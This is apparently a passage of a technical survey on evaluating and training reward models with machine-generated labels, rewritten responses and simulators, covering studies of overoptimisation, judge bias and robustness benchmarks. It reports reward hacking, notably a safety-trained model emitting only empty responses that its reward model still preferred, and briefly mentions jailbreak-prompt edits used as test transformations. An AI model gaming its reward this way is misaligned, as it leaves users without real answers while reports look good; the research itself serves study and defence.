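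Reward models learn from preference labels, which seem to leak less than complete answers do. Li and colleagues found a leakage score of 5.2% when they trained the students on labels from GPT-4o or Gemini using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. This is reassuring for developers who train on one model's labels and have a different model judge the results, but less so for a benchmark in which one model labels both the training pairs and the test pairs. In that case, the reward model learns to predict the labelling model's choices, including its mistakes, and the test counts those predictions as correct. A training method that picks up more of the labeller's habits will have a higher C, and may win for that reason alone.

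### A reward model in place of people

Researchers used one model for both training and test labels before GPT-3.5 was available. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer heavily optimises a language model for high scores from an imperfect reward model. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human raters.

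Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of responses, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They generated 100,000 labels, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses were really improving.

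One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score of the chosen response followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual output, and d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

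The experiment by Gao and colleagues strongly supports the claim that optimising against a learned reward model can make responses worse by the standard the reward model was trained to predict. It is weaker evidence about how much worse they get. The gold model and the proxies all started from GPT-3 models. If they all overrated a confident tone, for example, optimisation would make the responses more confident and raise both scores, and the experiment would record an improvement that people might not see. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Their results probably understate the harm from flaws that the proxies share with the gold model.

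*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes comparing proxy and gold scores as the standard way to study overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends this comparison to training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold scores.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) avoid one weakness of the original study by taking their gold and proxy models from different families. The gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Models from different families should share fewer quirks, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they still share some. Aouad and colleagues found that the best gold score a developer can reach grows very slowly with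 the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

Researchers also use gold models for the more demanding task of ranking training methods. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) proposed enlarging a small preference dataset by generating artificial numerical representations of responses instead of new text. They used a gold reward model called Skywork to judge which reward models picked the best of 16 responses. On HH-RLHF data enlarged fourfold, the new method scored 1.94, compared with 1.78 for the best text-based method. They then fine-tuned language models on responses chosen by two of the reward models and had GPT-4 compare the results. GPT-4 preferred the new method's model 61% of the time. This agreement makes it less likely that the new method won because of a quirk in Skywork, but it doesn't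 rule out a preference that Skywork and GPT-4 share.

### Whether another judge picks another winner

Sometimes the winning method does change with the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which response pairs to label during DPO training: random selection and active selection, which looks for pairs that should be especially informative. In each run, the same reward model or language model supplied the training labels and judged the trained model against its starting point. The table shows win rates on UltraFeedback for two of the judges.

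| Judge | Model trained | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 74.3% | 63.1% |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 77.3% | 62.1% |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% |

Random selection won every time with DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, and lost every time with Skywork. With GPT-5 as the judge and a larger Qwen model, random selection won again, by 54.7% to 49.0%. However, each figure averages only three training runs, and some varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points for active selection with Llama under DeBERTa. Changing the judge also changed the training labels, so the reversal does not show that DeBERTa and Skywork would disagree about the same trained models.

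Oh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B with labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety, and then used Beaver to evaluate the result. From step 500 onwards, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet Beaver preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time, presumably because it scored empty responses as safe. An evaluator that rewarded answering the prompt would have exposed the problem.

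*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) compares language models with human raters. On 32 examples that both had judged, the language models disagreed about which of four methods was best and did not consistently reproduce the human ranking. One of them, DeepSeek, chose a different winner on 42 of 96 examples when the researchers reversed the order of the responses. The human raters also disagreed with each other a good deal, and 32 examples are too few to settle which method is best.

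In other studies, the choice of judge made little difference. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks, and replacing a Claude judge with a DeepSeek one left the order almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.989). Four judges in *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) ranked 12 models almost identically. In *CoEval* (2026), leaving out judges made by the same company as the model under test changed no rankings and changed scores by at most 0.016.

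The ranking condition suggests one way to reconcile these results. A dozen language models of different sizes and ages are likely to differ widely in quality, and a moderate difference in shared errors does not reverse a large lead. Two training methods applied to the same model often differ by only a few points, so the same difference in shared errors can change which one ranks higher. Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because judges that share a mistake will agree about it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, so a judge from another company is not necessarily independent.

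### The case for generated labels

If the generator's errors are independent of both reward models' errors, researchers can make up for the smaller lead by adding test pairs, which is cheap when a language model labels them.

Benchmarks with generated labels need more pairs to rank reward models reliably. Suppose reward models A and B choose different responses on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and A's 5-point lead on human labels shrinks to 1.3 points on generated ones. The standard error of the lead is about 1.4 points, so the test would rank B first by chance about 18% of the time. With 10,000 pairs, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. More pairs would not help if the labelling model and a reward model made the same mistakes.

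Training can also work despite a lot of random noise in the labels. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them, and the gold score still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. Most of the changes were in pairs whose responses had similar gold scores, but in every pair the better response was still more likely to be labelled the winner.

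Wu found that consistently wrong labels did much more damage than random noise. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed 40% of a small reward model's preferences, while reversing the clearest 30% changed only 23%. Language models may well make systematic mistakes on close pairs, since small differences in style can decide them. Simulations that succeed with random noise therefore only partly justify using real generated labels.

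More accurate labellers give better protection against shared mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 90% of the time about which of two Romanian answers was more relevant to the question. When it scored answers one at a time for faithfulness to their sources, agreement was 86%, compared with 82% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. At 90% agreement, a 5-point lead shrinks only to 4 points, and cancelling it takes a correlation difference of 0.14, nearly five times the difference needed at 63% agreement.

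Agreement still depends heavily on the task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked language models to predict which responses people prefer when private information is at stake. Without special training, the models were right 43% to 52% of the time on a three-way measure, which the paper describes as near chance. After training on human judgements, the best model reached 83%.

There is also some direct evidence that a language model can rank training methods as people do. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared models trained on cheaply produced HH-RLHF labels with models trained on the original labels or on random ones. Four annotators judged 250 pairs of responses, and their verdicts matched the language model's. With DPO, models trained on the cheap labels did worse than those trained on the original labels but better than those trained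 on random ones. With a related training method, they did better than both. The 250 pairs were split across six comparisons, two for each of three training setups, so the check could detect only large differences.

Robustness tests use pairs chosen to break a correlation, but none of these agreement rates was measured on such pairs. A generator that agrees with people on 95% of agreeing pairs and 78% of conflicting ones would average 90% on a dataset in which 30% of the pairs conflict. On the conflicting pairs alone, a 5-point lead would shrink to 2.8 points, not the 4 points implied by the 90% average. Using the ranking condition therefore requires measuring s on the same kind of pairs as the test.

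## Tests built from responses that a language model rewrote

Researchers can also have a language model change one attribute of a response and keep the rest, so that the pair's label follows from the edit. If the edit adds a factual error, the original should score higher. If it only rewords the response, the two versions should score the same. This method doesn't require a language model to judge which response is better, but the labels depend on the model making exactly the requested edit.

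### What makes an edit valid

Such a pair is a fair test only if the edit changes the intended attribute, changes nothing else that matters, and leaves the assumed label correct. Suppose a researcher tests whether a reward model favours long answers by asking a language model to pad an answer about aspirin without adding information. The researcher expects the two versions to tie. The edit fails if the new version isn't longer than the original. It also fails if the language model adds a warning about stomach bleeding, because the reward model might then score the new version higher for the warning rather than for its length. Even if the edit is perfect, a tie can be the wrong label. If readers dislike padding, a reward model is right to score the shorter version higher.

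Reading the rewritten response is usually enough to check whether the intended attribute changed. Unintended changes are harder to spot because nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. In one HH-RLHF conversation, the assistant asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When the researchers told GPT-4o to make this response positive and change nothing else, it explained the service instead. Reading the two versions also cannot confirm the label, because it cannot show which one people would prefer.

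### Rewriting twice so that errors cancel

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues propose, measures how much an attribute affects a reward model's score. The attribute plays the part of the treatment and the score is the outcome. The quantity of interest is

E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

where R is the reward model's score, y₁ has the attribute, y₀ lacks it, and the two responses are otherwise identical.

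Comparing average scores in an existing dataset would give a confounded estimate if, for example, negative reviews contained more typos than positive ones. Comparing each response with its rewrite avoids that problem, but the difference then includes the effect of any typos the language model corrected. RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the response a second time, to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites. If the original has the attribute, the estimate for that response is

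R(x, second rewrite) − R(x, first rewrite)

If the original lacks the attribute, the order of subtraction is reversed. The average over all responses is the estimated effect.

One example tests whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. The original review begins with "It", has many misspelled words, and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero.

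To say when the errors cancel, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the target attribute w, the features z that rewriting leaves alone, and the features ξ that it may disturb. They make two assumptions. The disturbed features follow the same distribution whichever way the language model changes the attribute, and the score is a sum, f(x, w, z) + g(x, ξ), so that the disturbed features add the same amount whatever the attribute. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

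f(x, 1, z) + E[g(x, ξ)] − f(x, 0, z) − E[g(x, ξ)] = f(x, 1, z) − f(x, 0, z)

which is the effect of the attribute alone. The rewrites can be full of unintended changes as long as those changes are equally likely in both directions.

In one of RATE's own examples, a response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares people to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o turned it into a list of what the degree does not prepare them to do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the response positive again. RATE attributes the whole difference to sentiment, but the negative version also seems to have made false statements about the degree. Only the negative rewrite introduced that error, so comparing the two rewrites does not cancel its effect.

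Reber and colleagues tested RATE on semi-synthetic data, which they made by adding typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. They then estimated the effect of starting with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimates from the raw comparison and from single rewriting became more negative, while RATE's stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that single rewriting can mislead, but weaker evidence for RATE, because GPT-4o corrects typos whether it rewrites a review to start with a vowel or a consonant, and the errors cancel in that case. The test suits RATE much as IHDP's formulas suited TARNet. A harder test would use a rewriter that corrects typos only when it makes a review start with a consonant.

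Their next check is more demanding because they did not deliberately introduce the rewriting errors. It replaces the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length. They selected reviews so that the share of long ones rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. Both rewriting methods estimated a length effect near zero throughout, but the single-rewrite estimate shifted as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, while RATE's did not.

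On real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the raw comparison did, so some of the apparent bias towards long responses may come from the evaluation data. RATE measures only how sensitive the score is to the attribute, so it doesn't need to assume a correct label. Deciding whether that sensitivity is a fault still requires knowing what people want.

### Edits that should leave the ranking unchanged

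*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs with one response known to be better. It applies 28 transformations to the pairs and checks whether reward models still choose the better response. Some transformations paraphrase a text, add typos or put ten quotation marks on each side of it. Others target particular subjects, for example by shortening variable names in computer code or adding a "jailbreak" prompt to a harmful request.

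Most of the transformations change both responses in the same way, which makes the label easier to defend. Adding twenty quotation marks to a response makes it uglier, so a lower score would be reasonable, but adding them to both responses shouldn't change which one is better. A few transformations are designed to favour the worse response. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the faulty one. The label is still right if the rater cares about whether the program works.

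The checks on the labels vary in strength. Fixed templates ensure that additions such as quotation marks keep the meaning. Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 on an automatic measure for back-translation, conversion to speech and back, and the deletion of a random word, though a sentence that loses the word "not" may still pass. They also read through transformed examples but did not collect new human preferences for the transformed pairs. They acknowledge that the paraphrases, which Llama-3-70B wrote, have no strict guarantee of equivalent meaning.

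Reward models did substantially worse on many of the transformed pairs, and in some cases worse than guessing. One of the clearest failures was in mathematics. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model had apparently relied partly on the benchmark's correlation between format and correctness. This result supports an existence claim without requiring trust in a language model, because a simple rule made the edit and the mathematics stayed the same.

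Of seven conventional reward models, the one that scored best on RewardBench lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A ranking on the original pairs therefore predicts the ranking on edited pairs poorly, although strong models with close scores would switch places fairly easily.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response y with human score s and paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

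(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where α sets how heavily to penalize a difference between the two scores. The table compares this regularized model with a standard one before and after the transformations.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard, before | Standard, after | Regularized, before | Regularized, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
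| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The regularized model loses less accuracy than the standard model in every part. On safety, though, it is less accurate both before and after the transformations. Its smaller drop there is therefore no reason to choose it, since a reward model that guessed at random would have no drop.

Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so better results on the paraphrase test alone would be weak evidence of robustness. But the average drop on the other transformations also shrank, from 15.9 to 8.3 points on chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on reasoning. Training on paraphrases therefore helped with other kinds of edits too, and patterns common to Llama-3-70B's paraphrases do not easily explain that improvement.

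### When a drop is larger than chance

Accuracy on a few hundred pairs can fall by chance, and accuracy alone misses cases where a reward model becomes less confident without changing its choice. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, propose a statistical test that addresses both problems. For each pair, they convert the difference in scores into the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins, and subtract the probability after the edit from the probability before it. If D̄ is the mean of these differences over N pairs and s is their standard deviation, then

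t = D̄ / (s/√N) and effect size = D̄ / s

To estimate how often chance would produce a t this large, Reward Auditor flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates t, and repeats this many times. This simulates chance because a difference is as likely to be positive as negative if the edit has no systematic effect. If c of B random versions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Reward Auditor reports a weakness only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a margin the researcher chose.

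The margin matters because a large test can detect a trivial drop. An average drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a t-statistic of 1 with 100 pairs and about 4.5 with 2,000, but the effect size is 0.1 in both cases.

Zang and colleagues apply ten kinds of edit and control the rate of false alarms across them. Without this correction, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the edits did harm.

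The effect size can still be misleading. Suppose an edit cuts the probability from 0.95 to 0.05 on 2% of pairs and leaves the rest unchanged. The average fall is 0.018 and the effect size is 0.14. Another edit that lowers the probability by about 0.018 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.009, has an effect size of 2, although it changes hardly any choices. A developer worried about rare but serious errors would need to count reversed choices as well.

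A low p-value makes it likely that the drop would recur on new pairs with the same kind of edit, but it does not show that the edits were valid. If a rewriter tends to damage the better response, a lower probability may be correct, and more data will only make the mistaken finding of poor robustness more statistically significant. The test also does not cover edits that the researchers did not try.

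### Training on edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use edited answers for training. Their method, Crome, adds new pairs to UltraFeedback in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to each prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. Gemini improves the rejected answer, or worsens the preferred one, on a single attribute. The improved version should beat its original and the worsened version should lose to it.
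3. The researchers attach an unrelated prompt to pairs of original and edited answers, and label each pair a tie.
4. A plain reward model, trained only on the original data, scores the new pairs. The researchers keep the pairs on which it disagrees with the label or is unsure.

The ties are there because improving one attribute often changes others. A clearer answer may also be longer, so a reward model trained on the improved answers could learn to reward length. If neither answer addresses the prompt, length should not decide between them. For a gap of d between the two scores, the tie loss is

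−½[log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

It is lowest at equal scores, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.55 at a gap of three points.

The tie labels are correct only if people have no preference between two irrelevant answers, but some might prefer the shorter one. A reward model could also learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic but still reward it when they are relevant, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

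The filter in the last step can raise the share of wrong labels. It drops a win if the plain reward model already gives the labelled winner a probability of about 80% or more, and a tie if neither answer gets more than 70%. This removes easy pairs, but it also tends to keep wrongly labelled ones, because a plain reward model tends to disagree with wrong labels. Crome generates about 20 new pairs for each original pair and keeps about 2.5, or one in eight. If 2% of the generated labels were wrong and all of those pairs passed the filter, they would make up 16% of what remained. Gemini checks its own edits, but it may miss mistakes it made while writing them.

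The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other prompts. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together and predict which is better.

| Test set | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

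Crome is more accurate than RRM on both benchmarks, but only part of its lead on reWordBench reflects greater robustness. It leads by 5.3 points on RewardBench and 8.0 points on reWordBench, so the transformations add only 2.7 points to its lead. By the researchers' own measure, Crome loses 19.8% of its accuracy between the two benchmarks and RRM loses 21.5%.

Most of the test edits don't resemble the edits Crome trains on. It never trains on added quotation marks, typos or jailbreak prompts, so improvement on those is better evidence of robustness than improvement on edits like the ones it trained on. But the improvement is very uneven. Across the 23 transformations that Srivastava and colleagues report, Crome leads RRM by an average of 9.1 points. Three jailbreak prompts and the swapped mathematics formats account for about 73% of the total lead, and without those four the average is 3.0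 points. Crome does 31.1 points worse than RRM when the test appends the faulty program to the correct one and vice versa. The average therefore depends on how many tests of each kind the benchmark includes, as with the settings in ACIC 2016.

The evidence that the ties matter is also mixed. With ties, Crome's lead over RRM rose from 3.5 to 5.4 points on RewardBench but fell from 9.2 to 8.1 points on reWordBench, which tests robustness more directly. These figures do not support Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that ties significantly improve robustness, at least for the unrelated-prompt ties in the main method. The lead on reWordBench was 12.5 points with another kind of tie, in which Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to keep its style but match the content of the preferred one.

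For the most part, models from different companies wrote the training and test edits. Gemini wrote the training edits, while GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for reWordBench, which the researchers had to rebuild because the original was not public. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, however, so a Gemma reward model might benefit more from Gemini's edits than another model would. With reward models that read both answers, Crome's lead on reWordBench was 9.1 points for Gemma and 3.0 for Alibaba's Qwen. With Bradley-Terry reward models, it was 5.2 points for Gemma and 8.4 for Qwen, so Gemma did not consistently benefit more. The choice of editor had a clearer effect, as accuracy on reWordBench fell from 73.1% to 67.9% when Gemma-3-27B named the attributes and edited the answers instead of Gemini.

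The most persuasive evidence of robustness to length comes from unedited test answers. On 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the incorrect one, Crome scored 83.1% and RRM 68.6%. Crome's lead was much larger on these pairs than on RewardBench as a whole. But refusals of harmful requests are often short, and Crome's biggest improvement on RewardBench was in safety, so better judgement about harmful requests could explain part of the lead. Results for each subject would help to separate the two explanations.

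### Failures that nobody listed

A good result on a list of edits shows that a reward model withstands those edits. Developers usually want to know more, because using the model to train another or to select responses can lead to responses unlike any in the test. In the first version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Crome's performance on entirely new kinds of misleading feature "remains an empirical question".

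Best-of-n sampling gives a partial answer, because it tends to select responses that the reward model overrates, even for reasons nobody thought to test. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B answer harmful prompts and used each reward model to select one response. As the number of candidate responses rose from 2 to 32, the share of selections that an automatic classifier labelled harmful rose from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Despite its large lead on the jailbreak edits, Crome slowed the increase but did not prevent it.

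Researchers can also search for failures instead of listing them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, do this with a method called REFORM. To find good responses that a reward model underrates, they start with a language model that usually writes good responses. At each step it proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks one that leads to a low reward while keeping the text fluent. If the finished response y₊′ is still good but scores below the original bad response y₋, so that

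R(x, y₊′) < R(x, y₋)

the search has found a failure. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, REFORM starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high rewards.

The label is the weak point, because a response may deserve its low score. Suppose 950 of 1,000 generated responses are good, and the reward model gives low scores to 10% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. The search reports 140 failures, but 45 of those are bad responses that the reward model scored correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to assess whether the responses had kept their intended quality. They also suggest collecting human preferences for the responses the search finds, which would be a stronger check.

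In experiments on HH-RLHF and a second safety dataset, REFORM found failures among good responses more effectively than random edits or prompts that named an attribute to change. On bad responses, the simpler methods worked about as well as REFORM. A list of edits can therefore miss failures that depend on the particular reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for failures around the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, corrected the labels and retrained the model. They report that this made it more robust when Llama-3-70B padded responses, or capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words. The search did not target these changes, so the improvement is evidence that the training generalizes, but the researchers still chose the four changes in advance.

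A search like this is best suited to showing that failures exist. The number of failures it finds does not show how often they occur in ordinary use, because the search looks for rare responses. Finding none would not show that a reward model is safe to optimise against either, because REFORM explores only continuations that are likely under its own language model. A different model trained for longer could produce responses that the search never tried.

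## Varying the simulator so that no method is favoured throughout

Researchers can change the simulator and check whether a method still outperforms the others, without collecting new human labels. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* ends by recommending that researchers compare methods that differ in only one respect, and that they vary the simulator from the settings that suit the new method most to those that suit it least.

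### One difference at a time

TARNet and causal forest differ in both estimation strategy and type of model, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Curth and van der Schaar prefer comparing a new estimation strategy with older strategies that use the same type of model, or a new type of model with older types under the same strategy. In the HH-RLHF experiment, comparing Adversarial with Multihead meets this standard, but comparing it with Base does not.

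The second recommendation requires a simulator with an adjustable setting that matters to the method. Kinyanjui and Johansson (2021) built several such settings into *ADCB*, a simulator of Alzheimer's disease. They fitted it to the records of 870 patients and took each drug's average effect from published trials. One setting, ε, is the probability that a patient receives a randomly chosen treatment instead of one that depends on their diagnosis. At ε = 1 there is no confounding, and confounding increases as ε falls.

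Another setting, γ, is the ratio between a drug's effects in two subtypes of the disease. Changing γ doesn't change the average effect. If the subtypes are equally common and the average effect is 3 points, γ = 1 gives every patient an effect of 3, while γ = 2 gives effects of 2 and 4. A simple linear S-learner assumes the effect is the same for everybody, which is exactly right at γ = 1 and less accurate as γ increases. A paper proposing a more flexible method should therefore include γ = 1, where flexibility doesn't help.

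*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot et al., 2025) goes further and draws whole simulators at random from a user-defined class. It compares four methods on 500 simulators from each of several classes. A method called DCM had the lowest average error on simulators with linear formulas (0.15, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 for the others) but the highest on simulators with small neural networks (0.028, compared with 0.009 to 0.016). The linear comparison is not fully reliable, because one of the other methods failed to produce an answer 53% of the time.

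A benchmark that samples simulators at random can still favour some methods. Panayiotou and colleagues warn that their program rarely draws some kinds of simulator, such as linear ones, unless the user asks for them. The average result also depends on the mix of simulators. If a new method leads by 4 points in one class and trails by 2 points in another, it leads by 2.5 points on average when three quarters of the simulators come from the first class, but trails by 0.5 points when one quarter do. Because the average can change this much with the mix, results for each class are more useful.

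### Whether simulation is necessary

Poinsot and colleagues argue that synthetic experiments are "essential and necessary" for judging methods that answer causal questions. A simulator supplies the missing potential outcomes and lets researchers change one feature at a time, and its results don't depend on the peculiarities of a few real datasets. They also recommend testing fitted simulators such as RealCause on fully synthetic data before relying on them.

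They attach conditions to this argument. Researchers should describe the models they simulate, the questions they ask, the training data, the procedure that generates the examples, and how often that procedure produces each kind of example. They should also test methods where the methods' assumptions fail, and add complications one at a time. The field should share standard tools for evaluation without settling on a few datasets whose quirks methods can exploit.

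Poinsot and colleagues show why it is useful to test a method outside its assumptions. The method CausalNF assumes that every variable is a smooth and reversible function of its random noise. When they broke this assumption by transforming the noise, CausalNF's errors did not increase significantly. They then trained it on data from two causal models that produce identical observations but different counterfactuals. No method could tell these models apart from the data, but CausalNF always learned the same one and made large errors when the other had generated the data. The theory predicts that CausalNF cannot distinguish the models, but not that it will always learn the same one.

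Gentzel and colleagues, by contrast, want more evaluation on empirical data. Johansson (2024), in *IncomeSCM*, argues that simulators designed by hand are often too simple, while those fitted to data often don't let researchers change the confounding. Johansson's own simulator combines the two approaches. It learns people's initial circumstances from census data and mostly uses hand-written rules for how they change from year to year. The UltraFeedback labels described earlier are similar, in that a hand-written formula combines scores from GPT-4.

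Poinsot and colleagues accept Gentzel and colleagues' objection that simulators leave out unknown influences, and they regard real experiments as a complement, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. But the case for simulation is weaker for reward models than for medical treatments. A patient cannot both receive and not receive a transplant, whereas a researcher can obtain the missing labels, though at some expense, by asking helpfulness raters to judge provocative prompts. Simulation still offers control, because nobody can instruct people to give truthfulness a weight of exactly one quarter, or have them relabel thousands of pairs under five different rules.

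### Several label generators

The easiest variation is to apply a different reward formula to the same scores. Suppose response A scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for following instructions, while response B scores 2 and 5. With weights of one quarter and three quarters, A's reward is 3.5 and B's is 4.25, so B wins. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so A wins. Switching between these formulas changes labels only on pairs where each response scores higher on one criterion, and these are the pairs that test robustness.

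At least one generator should break the new method's assumptions. The lower-score rule would do this for a method that estimates the two qualities separately and adds them. For Adversarial, a suitable generator would label refusals as preferred on provocative prompts and as rejected on ordinary ones, a distinction that the adversarial term may blur. If Adversarial still outperformed Multihead under that generator, its lead would be much less likely to come from a convenient match between the method and the labels. If it did worse, developers would know when to avoid it.

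New formulas do not help with mistakes in the scores themselves, so researchers also need generators from different model families. This is practical, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference labelling with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. But models from different companies can still be related, because one may have been trained on another's outputs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral models on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, then trained new students on those models' answers. The leakage score was still 19.3% when the intermediate models answered the same prompts and 22.3% when they answered different ones, not far below the 23.6% for direct training. A model trained on GPT-4o's answers would therefore be a poor second generator alongside GPT-4o.

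For benchmarks of edited responses, the equivalent is to hold whole types of edit out of training. If a reward model trains on 900 responses with typos and passes a test on 100 others with typos, it has learned to ignore typos, but the test doesn't show whether it ignores other edits. To find out, researchers can group related edits, such as spelling, formatting and added text, then train on all the groups except one and test on the one left out. Repeating this for each group shows where robustness carries over. A different language model should write the held-out edits, so that the reward model can't rely on the style of the one that wrote the training edits.

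In a placebo setting, the problem that a method claims to solve is absent. The placebo setting for confounding in the HH-RLHF experiment is ρ = 0.5, where Adversarial already had most of its lead over Base. A lead is evidence that the method handles confounding only if it grows as confounding increases. This growth is the difference between two leads, so it is harder to measure than either one. If the leads have independent standard errors of 1 point each, the growth has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and growth of less than about 2.8 points could easily be chance.

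Researchers could also run a placebo for the adversarial term with confounding left in place. They would train the second network to predict randomly shuffled objectives and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so the term would have no real information to remove. If Adversarial's lead over Multihead remained, it would have to come from some other effect of the extra term, such as the noise it adds to training.

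### Training on one generator and testing on another

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues tested published methods on each other's benchmarks. Two of the methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, detect genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. SFMEB ranked first in 13 of the 15 simulated settings from its own paper, but last in 17 of the 24 settings from MBCdeg's paper. MBCdeg ranked last in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. Changing the simulated data caused most of the decline, and changing the competitors made little difference.

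MBCdeg's developers generated their data with the software package of a rival method, TCC. This should have favoured TCC, but MBCdeg generally beat it, even in the settings where TCC did well. Beating a rival on its own simulator therefore did not guarantee success on a third party's. Nießl and colleagues also tested each of two methods for finding cancer subtypes on the other's benchmark, using real data, and one of the two held up well. They caution that four methods are too few to generalize from, and that a method can do worse when new users run it because they know it less well.

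Researchers can use label generators to separate training from testing. The table covers two training methods and two generators. All the numbers are invented. The test pairs are the same throughout, and the two generators agree on 80% of them.

| Training labels | Test labels | Plain method | New method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | Generator 1 | 66% | 72% | 6 |
| Generator 1 | Generator 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
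| Generator 2 | Generator 1 | 60% | 61% | 1 |
| Generator 2 | Generator 2 | 66% | 71% | 5 |

The new method leads clearly only when the same generator labels the training and test pairs. Some decline is normal when the generators differ. If they disagreed at random on 20% of pairs, the earlier formula for random errors would reduce a 6-point lead to 6 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 3.6 points, so random disagreement alone would not explain a fall to zero.

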